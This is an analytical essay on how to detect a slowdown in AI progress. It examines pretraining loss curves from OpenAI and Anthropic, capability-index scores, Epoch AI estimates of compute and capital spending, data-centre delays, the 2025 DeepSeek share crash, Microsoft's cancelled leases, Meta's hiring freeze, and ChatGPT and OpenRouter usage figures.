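Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wanted AI developers to use loss as a shared basis for safety limits. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He released Anthropic's curve and argued that loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit.

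His best evidence came from OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the losses and the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 (Orion) | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

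GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. At 14 points a year, that gain would take over a year and a half, but it took 11 months. The public ECI shows an 18-point gap, which is still more than a year of progress at that rate.

The figures also largely support the leaks about Orion. Its loss was about 0.03 below GPT-4's, a smaller improvement than the 0.08 drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. But Orion scored 10 points above GPT-4o, a sizable gain for a model without reasoning training. It looked weak because o1, which was already on sale, scored 5.5 points higher than Orion.

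Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update (which Kaplan calls Claude 3.6 Sonnet) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140, a gain of 10 points in eight months, or about 15 points a year. Their losses were nearly equal, meaning the base models predicted text about equally well.

Anyone who saw only OpenAI's loss curve at the end of 2025 would have concluded that progress had plateaued. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Gates's 2023 remark was therefore close to the truth about OpenAI's pretraining, but it was wrong about AI models in general, since GPT-4 has an ECI score of 126 and GPT-5.2 Pro has 155.

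In 2026 the loss curve was misleading in the opposite direction, suggesting a speedup in progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a note from METR, fits a bent line to OpenAI's figures. It reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a comparable break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). METR says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research.

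Commentators have offered simpler explanations for the sudden fall in loss:

- OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then in about March 2026 applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of computing power to spare. From GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 in autumn 2026, the average fall is about 0.04 a year, roughly twice the old rate and a quarter of the new one.
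- The measurement may be at fault. OpenAI used a small set of text from its own codebase, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that newer models do well on it because their training included more code. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible.
- OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the chart may hide some of the progress made in 2024.

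In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested Ord's objection about code on 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. Ivanov measured their base models' loss on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences in tokens. The choice of text hardly changed the results. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI's models may differ from open ones.

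A company could also shift its loss curve, on purpose or by accident, because loss depends on the training mix and the format of the test text. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be as capable as any other. Each company measures loss on its own text, so outsiders can't compare losses between companies, only how steeply the curves fall.

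Anthropic's loss curve ends with three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, reports that the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored clearly higher than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. The curve shows how far unreleased models can be ahead of released ones, but Anthropic chose when to publish it.

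### The case that scaling is near its limits

Marcus argued in 2022 that lower loss means better prediction of text, which is not the same as comprehension, and that scaling laws are observations that could stop holding at any time. He thought neural networks needed to be combined with systems that manipulate symbols, as ordinary computer programs do. He has since argued that reasoning models which write and run code vindicate him. He has a point, because larger pretraining alone did not produce o3. But he had predicted a wall, and companies got past the difficulty within months by adding other methods. The ECI frontier is now almost 50 points above GPT-4.

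A more pressing argument is that the newer methods grew quickly because they started small. When OpenAI (2025) released o3, it reported that it had used ten times more computing power for both reinforcement learning and reasoning, and that performance was still improving. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing power for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning. It can increase reinforcement learning a hundredfold while only doubling the total. Another tenfold increase would then multiply the total more than fivefold, so growth in reinforcement learning must slow to the growth in computing power as a whole.

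The pattern at individual companies fits this argument. In a late-2026 comment on the page *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the writer nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, also about twofold, and they then overtook OpenAI's. If each company got a one-time boost from reinforcement learning, at different times, Anthropic's recent speed-up is not evidence that progress is compounding. The current pace would also depend partly on a method whose gains will slow as it matures.

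Cost also limits longer reasoning, because a company pays for it with every answer. Ord has argued that the cost of running AI agents is rising exponentially, and that some models already cost nearly as much per hour as a person. But the price of a given level of ability has been falling quickly, so a model that costs too much this year may be affordable next year.

The shortage of text looks less serious than it did in 2024. OpenAI's loss fell faster than ever in 2026, which should not have happened if the shortage had capped pretraining. However, OpenAI measures that loss on code, so it may not reflect progress on other subjects. Pachocki expects another burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, and further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. The loss would take about five or six months to fall from 0.76 to that range at the 2026 pace, and about three years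 at the earlier pace. A chief scientist has reasons to be optimistic in public, but the new figures make it hard to argue that pretraining has stopped working.

Ivanov's estimate suggests how much a real limit on pretraining would slow progress. Among the open models, ECI scores at a given loss rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 for the best open models overall. If pretraining stopped improving and everything else went on as before, progress would roughly halve, which would be a plateau but far from a standstill. The 95% interval runs from 35% to 75% of the full pace, and Ivanov doubts that the figure would apply directly to the leading companies. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's loss barely changed, but its models improved faster than before because reasoning was new. The current argument for limits is strongest if no comparable method is on the way, and loss curves can't show whether one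 is.

### What a leak about a general plateau would contain

AI progress would plateau overall only if all the training methods weakened together, or if the remaining ones could not make up for the one that failed. Each method shows up differently in public signals.

| Method | Sign that it has stalled | November 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining | Loss stops falling although training runs grow | Slow gains at OpenAI | Loss falling seven times as fast at OpenAI |
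| Reinforcement learning | Models with equal loss stop improving | Large gains beginning with o1 | Open models still gaining about 7 ECI points a year at equal loss |
| More computation per answer | Longer reasoning stops raising scores | Large gains beginning with o1 | Models apparently differ in how well they use it |

A leak that one training method has stopped working is evidence about that method only. The most informative detail is what the company did next. If it moved researchers and computing power to another method that was producing results, as OpenAI did with o1, the leak describes a change of method. Staff reports that the new method had also stalled would be much more worrying.

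The report also has to be about a finished model, because a base model that insiders try before its reinforcement learning may gain 20 points before launch, as the jump from GPT-4o to o3 shows. A useful leak would compare two finished models on the same tasks, with similar amounts of reasoning, and would give the scores. A phrase like "below expectations" doesn't give the size of the shortfall, and even a real shortfall of a point or two would be within the usual scatter.

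To be good evidence of a plateau, the same result would have to come from separate teams at two or more companies, since one company can botch a training run or fall behind for two years, as OpenAI apparently did in pretraining. The result would also have to last, because even a halving of the pace takes most of a year to show in public scores, and insiders' tests are noisy too, although insiders see each model earlier. If staff at two companies independently reported that their last few finished models had barely improved, despite more pretraining, more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, readers would have good reason to expect a plateau before public charts showed one.

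## Spending, computing power and hiring

Pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning all use computing power, which companies must order and pay for long before they train anything with it. A cut in spending could therefore be an earlier sign of a plateau than a launch or a leak. In early 2025, a crash in chip shares and reports of cancelled data-centre leases persuaded many investors that a cut was coming, but the companies went on to spend more than ever.

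### What the figures measure

Capital spending is the money a company pays for things it will use for years, such as buildings, power equipment and chips. For AI, analysts usually add up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that these five held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that their capital spending quadrupled between GPT-4's release and early 2026.

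The five companies' total capital spending is a loose guide to AI progress. It includes ordinary warehouses and offices. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build many of the best models, also rent much of their computing power from other companies. Spending can fall for financial reasons too. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the five companies' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Past that point they need loans or savings to keep building, so expensive credit could slow construction even if models were improving just as fast.

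Chip sales track computing power more closely than spending does. Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100s. A dollar buys more computing power each year, so the computing power bought can keep growing even when spending levels off. Epoch AI's figures for the last quarter of 2025 imply that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 2.3 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on H100s.

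Even H100-equivalents can mislead, because they measure only arithmetic speed and ignore other things that determine how fast a chip runs a model. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into one model:

training compute = chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × time

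One hundred H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 30% of that speed, perform about 1.6 × 10²³ operations in two months. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which 200,000 H100s would complete in a little over three months at the same speed per chip. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

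Part of that growth came from longer training runs. Epoch AI found that frontier runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. If the other sources of growth continued at the same rate, growth in training compute would then fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year, even without budget cuts.

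### From an order to a model

The time between an order and a working chip depends on how much a company wants. Epoch AI estimated these delays in 2025:

| What limits the company | Rough investment | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
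| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The largest AI data centers now draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Epoch AI found that they took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach that size after construction began. It dates the start of construction from satellite images of cleared land or from building permits. It assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing. It estimates power capacity partly from the cooling equipment. These estimates could be off by a factor of two, though they were within a factor of 1.5 at the sites where Epoch could check them.

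Getting power to a data center can take longer than building its shell. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, puts the time to build the shell at 18 to 24 months in most American markets and the average wait for power at four years.

Then the company has to train the model. xAI went from construction to release unusually quickly, in nine or ten months. It built its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, had about 100,000 H100s running there by September 2024, and released Grok 3, the model it trained on them, in February 2025. A company that builds at a normal pace and also tests its model at length needs two years or more, so cancelling a building project may not affect its models until two years later. A cut in chip orders for an existing building could affect them within about a year.

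Construction delays can make growth in computing power look erratic. Suppose the world's AI capacity is due to grow 2.6-fold in a year, from 100 units to 260, but half of the new capacity comes late. Capacity ends the year at 180 units, which looks like a slowdown. When the delayed 80 units arrive a few months later, growth looks unusually fast.

Patrizio reported in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (July 2026) that as much as half of that capacity could be delayed. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, dispute that the building boom is faltering. They counted more than 24 gigawatts at an advanced stage of construction and due in 2027, at just 40 sites, most of which already had cooling and electrical equipment outside. They forecast 43 gigawatts for 2027. An investor who thought that too high had guessed 25, which those 40 sites alone would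 nearly reach. Their firm sells data about this industry and has an interest in its growth, but installed equipment is better evidence than an announcement or a guess.

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis also forecast that every tenfold increase in computing power would add about a year to the delays, and that investors would wait for results before paying for the next step. OpenAI's computing power was then growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have reached a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but the longer delays would push that back to about 2035. The leading companies have not slowed yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that spending on computing power was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. The forecast may still turn out to be right. Epoch AI had allowed for one or two more years of fast growth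 in training compute, because companies could devote a larger share of their chips to training.

### What a freeze in training compute would do

Suppose the chips did stop coming. Epoch AI estimated the effect in the paper behind the ECI, with a formula that separates computing power from better methods:

C = k · ln(F) + b

C is a model's ability and F is its training compute. The number k determines how much ability rises when a developer multiplies the compute without changing the method, and b measures the quality of the training methods and data. If training compute stayed constant, ability could rise only if b rose.

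To find k, Epoch AI looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in a family share a training recipe and differ in size, so differences in ability should come from computing power. The average k was 0.168. A fivefold increase in training compute therefore adds 0.168 × ln 5, or about 0.27 units of ability. Epoch AI then worked out b for the frontier models and found that it had risen by about 0.30 a year. The two parts add up to 0.57, close to the 0.55 units a year by which the frontier actually rose. (They have to add up roughly, because Epoch AI obtained b by subtracting the compute part from each model's ability.)

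If training compute stopped growing, the frontier would rise by 0.30 units a year instead of 0.55, a little over half the pace. On the public ECI, growth would fall from 14 points a year to about 7.6. This plateau would take most of a year of launches to detect.

The estimate could easily be wrong, because k comes from a dozen models and differs between the families:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain with training compute frozen (95% interval) | Share of the 0.55 pace |
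|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 55% |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 73% |

Epoch AI trusts the Llama 3.1 figure least but had no strong reason to drop it. Epoch AI's overall range is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so progress after a freeze could continue at anywhere from a fifth to nine tenths of the pace. Other estimates of how fast algorithms improve suggest the lower half of that range. Epoch AI's central figure implies that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, but the review of its 2025 work uses threefold. With k at 0.168, that would give only 0.18 units a year, a third of the pace.

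The 0.55 is also an average over the periods before and after progress accelerated in 2024. In the same paper, the frontier rose by 0.35 units a year before the acceleration and 0.69 after it. If training compute contributed 0.27 throughout, algorithms added less than 0.1 a year before the acceleration and about 0.42 after it. A freeze in training compute would then have removed three quarters of the pace in 2023 but would remove only about 40% of today's. The 40% may be too low, because reinforcement learning drove many of the recent gains and itself used rapidly growing amounts of computing power.

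A partial slowdown would be harder to detect. If training compute grew 2.2-fold a year instead of 5-fold, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, frontier progress would slow by about a quarter, or 3.4 ECI points a year. After a year of monthly releases, the error in the measured change in slope would still be a little over 2 points a year, so someone watching the ECI could not be confident that progress had slowed.

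All these figures describe a case where only training runs stop growing. Researchers also need chips to try out new ideas, and a shortage would probably reduce those experiments too. Epoch AI has pointed out that some improvements only help at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, makes computing power 10 to 50 times as effective in large training runs, but improvements of this kind can bring little benefit or even do harm in small ones. A company without enough chips might overlook the next such improvement.

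### A forecast for time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put this dependence on experiments at the centre of their forecast. In their model, a time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and algorithms improve only as fast as the computing power for experiments allows. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's computing power had grown at roughly steady rates, so they concluded that one grows in proportion to the other:

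future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

All growth rates here are measured on a log scale. If compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, a time horizon that had doubled every four months would double every eight. If compute stopped growing, the time horizon would eventually stop growing too, whereas Epoch AI's estimate implies it would keep growing at about half its previous pace. The results differ because Epoch AI holds only training compute fixed and assumes research continues as before.

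Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. If the model is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for models trained on too little text for their size. But the line flattened slightly at the top, most time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the test covered only two families.

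One forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI models would then reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate on the same tasks, the delay is seven years. Distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to take place after the slowdown.

Part of this forecast is already out of date. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, models would complete half of all one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) around the middle of 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks. The acceleration also weakens the assumption that time horizons had grown at a constant rate. The forecast remains useful for longer tasks and higher reliability, where a slowdown in 2028 could still delay progress by years.

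The model also leaves out the possibility that AI systems do enough research to make up for missing chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and in an appendix they add researchers' labour as a second input alongside experiments. If that labour kept growing while chips ran short, the slowdown would be milder. For example, if training compute and algorithms each account for half of progress, and experiments and labour each account for half of algorithmic progress, a complete freeze in chips would slow progress to a quarter of its earlier pace. These shares are only illustrative, because nobody has measured them well.

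### Chip growth fell while models improved faster

The closest thing to a real test began in 2024, when growth in chip sales slowed sharply. Epoch AI estimates that the industry added about 91,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia and Google chips in the last quarter of 2022 and about 534,000 a year later, a nearly sixfold rise. Since then, the additions have grown only about 2.5-fold a year, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. That is about half the earlier growth rate on a logarithmic scale.

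Frontier capabilities, however, began to improve faster. In 2024 the ECI began to rise almost twice as fast as before, and time horizons began to double more quickly. Anyone using chip sales to predict the pace of progress would have forecast a slowdown just as progress sped up.

A delay explains some of this, because companies installed the chips from the 2023 surge over the following months and trained models on them in 2024 and 2025. But the slower growth of 2024 should then have shown up by 2026, and it hasn't.

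Another reason is that developers use all the chips they own, including those from earlier years, so growth in total computing power falls more gradually than growth in the yearly additions. Suppose the industry adds 1 unit of computing power in its first year, 6 in the second, and then 2.5 times the previous addition each year, so 15 and 37.5. The total goes from 1 to 7, 22 and 59.5, growing 7-fold, then 3.1-fold, then 2.7-fold. Epoch AI's figures for the real total look similar, with a tripling in 2025.

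The leading companies took a growing share of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world total. But the top developers hold less than half of all AI chips, so world sales could slow considerably before those developers were affected, or keep rising while one of them ran short.

It is unclear whether growth is slowing further. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) mention some evidence in *The Epoch Brief* that it is, but the change is not statistically significant. Epoch AI notes that it may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its new Rubin chips but had recorded no sales of them by the end of its July quarter. A dip of one or two quarters around a new chip is weak evidence of a slowdown, as is a quiet month between model launches. Broadcom, which makes Google's chips, doubled its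 shipments in a single quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times what Nvidia and Google together had added in the last quarter of 2023.

### DeepSeek and the fall in chip shares

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests. DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3, the base model for R1, at about $5.6 million. A week later Nvidia's shares fell by 17% in a day, reducing its market value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

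Investors concluded from the $5.6 million figure for training DeepSeek's V3 that AI companies would need far fewer chips than planned. But that figure covered only the final training run, at an assumed rental price for the chips. It left out earlier research and experiments, and what DeepSeek spent on buying its chips. V3's efficiency was also less surprising than it looked. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold to sixfold a year, a model released in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4, could match GPT-4 with 7 to 23 times less compute.

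The crash reflected investors' lower expectations for Nvidia's profits. Even if they had been right, that would not have been evidence of slower AI progress. A company that learns to train more efficiently can build the same model with fewer chips or a better one with the same number. In Epoch AI's formula, this raises b, and developers who keep buying chips gain from both terms.

The big technology companies kept spending after the crash. Within two weeks, Microsoft reaffirmed its plan to spend $80 billion in its financial year, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced $75 billion for 2025. Amazon followed with about $100 billion. Alphabet and Amazon both ended up spending more than they had announced. By Epoch AI's figures, customers worldwide bought about $51 billion of AI chips in the third quarter of 2025 and $60 billion in the fourth. Its estimates of units and prices put the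 fourth quarter of 2024 at about $29 billion, although the two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same chips. Nvidia's market value passed $4 trillion in July 2025. That month xAI released Grok 4, which used more than a hundred times as much training compute as DeepSeek's V3.

### Microsoft's cancelled leases

On 21 February, a month after the crash, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity with at least two landlords. In late March they reported that it had also dropped about two gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe. They thought Microsoft had more capacity than it expected to need, and many readers took this as the start of a bust. Microsoft later confirmed that it was slowing or pausing some early-stage projects, so the reports had some basis.

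Two gigawatts of data centres would cost over $60 billion at the cost per gigawatt of the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost around $35 billion according to Epoch AI. But some of the demand had moved to other companies. The analysts also said that Microsoft had decided not to support some of OpenAI's additional training, and that Google and Meta had taken over some of the space. OpenAI had announced a building programme called Stargate with Oracle and SoftBank in January.

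Microsoft's own spending did not fall either. It reached about $88 billion in the financial year that ended in June 2025, above the $80 billion plan, and by the autumn the company was telling investors it was short of capacity. Epoch AI attributes Microsoft's $68 billion of recent additions to physical assets, reported in March 2026, to AI. Adding up the leases of all the large companies, instead of watching one, would have shown little sign of a retreat.

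### Hiring

Hiring can change faster than data centre construction, because a company can freeze recruitment overnight but takes years to build or cancel a data centre. However, hiring is the hardest of these signals to interpret. Job adverts show what a company intends, and one advert may lead to ten hires or none. Headcount includes salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. The most sought-after researchers often move by private offer and never appear in the adverts.

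Meta froze hiring in its AI division in August 2025 while spending more on chips than ever. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the freeze two weeks after GPT-5's disappointing launch, and many people took it as another sign that the boom was ending. Meta, which had just recruited more than 50 AI researchers and engineers, some on enormous pay packages, said it was doing ordinary organisational planning. In October it cut about 600 jobs from the division and raised the lower end of its 2025 spending forecast from $66 billion to $70 billion. In January 2026 it announced plans to spend between $115 billion and $135 billion that year, and in April it released Muse Spark, its first new frontier model in a year.

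Hiring has become a more ambiguous signal as AI takes over part of the research. A company may stop recruiting because it has run out of money or promising ideas, or because each researcher now gets more done. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, was doubling roughly every month. This measures usage, and useful work has probably grown more slowly.

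Whitfill and colleagues' appendix allows a rough estimate of how much a hiring freeze could slow AI progress. If experiments and labour count equally, and a company normally triples its experimental computing power and doubles its research staff every year, its research input grows about 2.4-fold a year (√(3 × 2)). If it stops hiring, that growth falls to 1.7-fold (√3), which in the long run would slow algorithmic progress by about 40%. Algorithms account for roughly half of overall progress, so the total would slow by about a fifth, or 3 ECI points a year, which is too little to detect within a year. If agents doubled what the existing staff could do, the freeze would not slow progress.

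No study appears to have linked hiring at AI companies to later gains in their models, and the link in the formula above is only an assumption. Spending on computing power can help explain a hiring freeze. A company that stops hiring and cuts its chip orders at the same time is probably short of money or confidence. If its computing budget triples instead, it could be replacing researchers with chips, and its models may improve faster as a result. Meta's and OpenAI's budgets suggest that this second pattern may become common.

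## Usage figures, surveys and revenue

Figures on AI companies' customers come out far more often than new models do. Demand depends on holidays, prices and rival products as well as on what the models can do, so it can fall while models improve. Drops in usage made headlines in the summer of 2023 and twice in 2025, and none of them was good evidence about the models.

### What each figure counts

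| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Web traffic | Estimated visits to a website | Phone apps, and AI built into other products |
| Tokens processed | Text that models read and write | Whether the text was useful to anyone |
| Adoption surveys | Firms or people who say they use AI | How much they use it, and which model |
| Revenue | What customers pay | Free use, and any benefit beyond the price |

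Web traffic became a worse measure of usage as people moved to phones. According to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), ChatGPT's web traffic grew about 1.5-fold in the year to November 2025, while its weekly users roughly tripled. The gap is probably due to the phone app, which the traffic estimates from Similarweb, a web analytics firm, don't cover.

One product's traffic can also fall because people prefer a rival. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) puts ChatGPT's share of visits to generative AI websites at about 76% in June 2025 and 53% in May 2026, as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude grew. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT's traffic fell in November and December 2025 before recovering in January. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro both set ECI records during the two months of decline.

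### ChatGPT's first summer

In June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's launch, worldwide visits to its website fell by 9.7%, by Similarweb's first estimate. Fortune (2023) suggested people might be getting a little tired of chatbots. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, blamed the summer holidays and pointed out that searches for the game Minecraft were rising while searches for ChatGPT fell. But he also thought a product in a real boom would keep growing through the summer, and he concluded that ChatGPT's adoption was stagnating (Pastis, 2023, *ChatGPT suddenly 'isn't booming anymore,' Google A.I. researcher says*).

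ChatGPT's monthly visits kept falling, from 1.8 billion in May to 1.6 billion in June and 1.5 billion in July, according to Palazzolo in *OpenAI Quietly Releases Web Crawler*, and then to 1.4 billion in August. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Starts to Bounce Back in US as School Year Resumes* reports that US visits fell 10% in May, 15% in June and 4% in July. Similarweb had first put the June fall in the US at 10.3%, so the revision was nearly half as large as the drop that made the news.

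Students account for only part of this decline. Over those three months, American traffic fell by about 27%, and the share of users aged 18 to 24 fell from nearly 30% to just under 27%. If each group's share of visits matched its share of users, visits by 18- to 24-year-olds fell by about 34% and visits by older users fell by about 23%. The older group was larger, so it accounted for about three fifths of the total decline. These estimates are rough because Similarweb doesn't track children and some students are over 24.

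Autumn traffic was a better test of whether the holidays had caused the whole fall. If they had, traffic should have returned to its May 2023 level once classes resumed, but it didn't pass that level until May 2024. There was no slump in June 2024, when visits were heading for 2.9 billion, 16% more than in May, according to Similarweb's *ChatGPT Continued to Gain Traffic in June* (2024). OpenAI had just released GPT-4o and moved ChatGPT to a new web address, and both may have helped.

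Chollet was therefore roughly right about traffic to ChatGPT's website, which stagnated for almost a year. The ECI frontier also rose slowly over that period, since GPT-4o set a record in May 2024 with a score only 2.6 points above GPT-4's. But American traffic began to fall within about two months of GPT-4's release, too early to be a response to the slow progress that followed. Traffic had started climbing again before GPT-4o came out.

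### Correcting for the season

A reported figure can be split into three parts:

reported figure = trend × seasonal factor × noise

The seasonal factor is 1 in a normal month and below 1 when people use the product less. Suppose use grows by 10% a month, and holidays cut it to 0.6 of its normal level in June and July and 0.8 in August.

| | Trend, first year | Seasonal factor | Reported, first year | Reported, second year |
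|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 100 | 1 | 100 | 314 |
| May | 110 | 1 | 110 | 345 |
| June | 121 | 0.6 | 73 | 228 |
| July | 133 | 0.6 | 80 | 251 |
| August | 146 | 0.8 | 117 | 368 |
| September | 161 | 1 | 161 | 505 |

From May to June the reported figure falls by 34% (1.1 × 0.6 = 0.66), although growth never paused. In September it jumps by 38%, which wrongly suggests a boom. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier removes the seasonal factor, because it affects both years equally. The year-on-year ratio is 3.1 in every row (1.1¹² = 3.14).

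However, the year-on-year ratio is slow to show a real change. If growth stopped after the second May, the ratio would still be 2.9 in June, and in November it would be 1.8, which most readers would take for healthy growth. The warning sign is that the ratio keeps shrinking, by about 9% a month in this example.

Dividing each month by its seasonal factor gives a faster answer, but the factor has to come from several earlier years. If an analyst knows only that June's factor is between 0.55 and 0.65, the 73 in the table could be anything from 112 to 132 after adjustment. Underlying growth since May would then be between 2% and 20%, so the analyst could not tell a near-standstill from a doubling of the usual pace. In 2023 nobody had an earlier June to compare with. June 2024 didn't help much, because June traffic was about 0.9 times May's in 2023 and 1.16 times May's in 2024. If the seasonal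 factor was the same in both years, underlying growth that month was about 28 percentage points faster in 2024.

### OpenRouter's peak in May 2025

In August 2025 Futurism, a technology news site, reported that ChatGPT's use had collapsed when American schools closed. Daily use peaked at 97.4 billion tokens on 27 May, and the daily average fell from 79.6 billion in May to 36.7 billion in June. The following month, TechRadar's *ChatGPT registers huge surge in traffic as schools (and classes) resume* (2025) gave 78.3 billion for 18 September. The pattern seemed to match the school calendar almost perfectly.

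But the figures came from OpenRouter, not ChatGPT. OpenRouter gives software developers access to hundreds of models from different companies through one account. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) notes that OpenRouter has no data on the ChatGPT app, and that its traffic comes disproportionately from programs for coding and for chatting with fictional characters. Its traffic is also small. OpenAI's own service for developers handled about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in late 2025 (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), more than a hundred times the September figure.

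Usage in the weeks before May also contradicts the school-holiday explanation. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), an analysis of the service's weekly data, gives 788 billion tokens for OpenAI's models over four weeks starting around the second week of April 2025. That is about 28 billion a day during term time, which is less than in June. Over the following year, OpenAI's tokens on the service grew 9.5-fold. The last column below shows what steady growth at that rate would have produced.

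| 2025 | Reported tokens a day (billions) | Steady growth from April (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks from about mid-April | 28 | 28 |
| May average | 80 | 32 |
| June average | 37 | 40 |
| 18 September | 78 | 74 |

April, June and September all lie close to the steady line, but May is above it. Use jumped in May and returned to normal in June, and growth over the summer is enough to explain September without any effect from students. The last row covers a single busy weekday, so its close match is partly luck. That day's total also includes 18.7 billion tokens from GPT-5, which was not available in May.

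One model seems to account for much of the burst. DataFunTalk's *What 2025's AI API Market Data Reveals* describes the use of GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, as volatile, with a spike in May. It suggests OpenAI's marketing as the cause but gives no evidence. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study that OpenRouter helped to write, reports that science made up more than half of OpenAI's tokens on OpenRouter earlier in 2025 and under 15% by the end of the year. Across all models, about 80% of the science tokens concerned machine learning and AI, and homework is unlikely to involve that subject so heavily. A few developers running large automated jobs would fit these figures better than millions of pupils would, although the data don't identify the customers.

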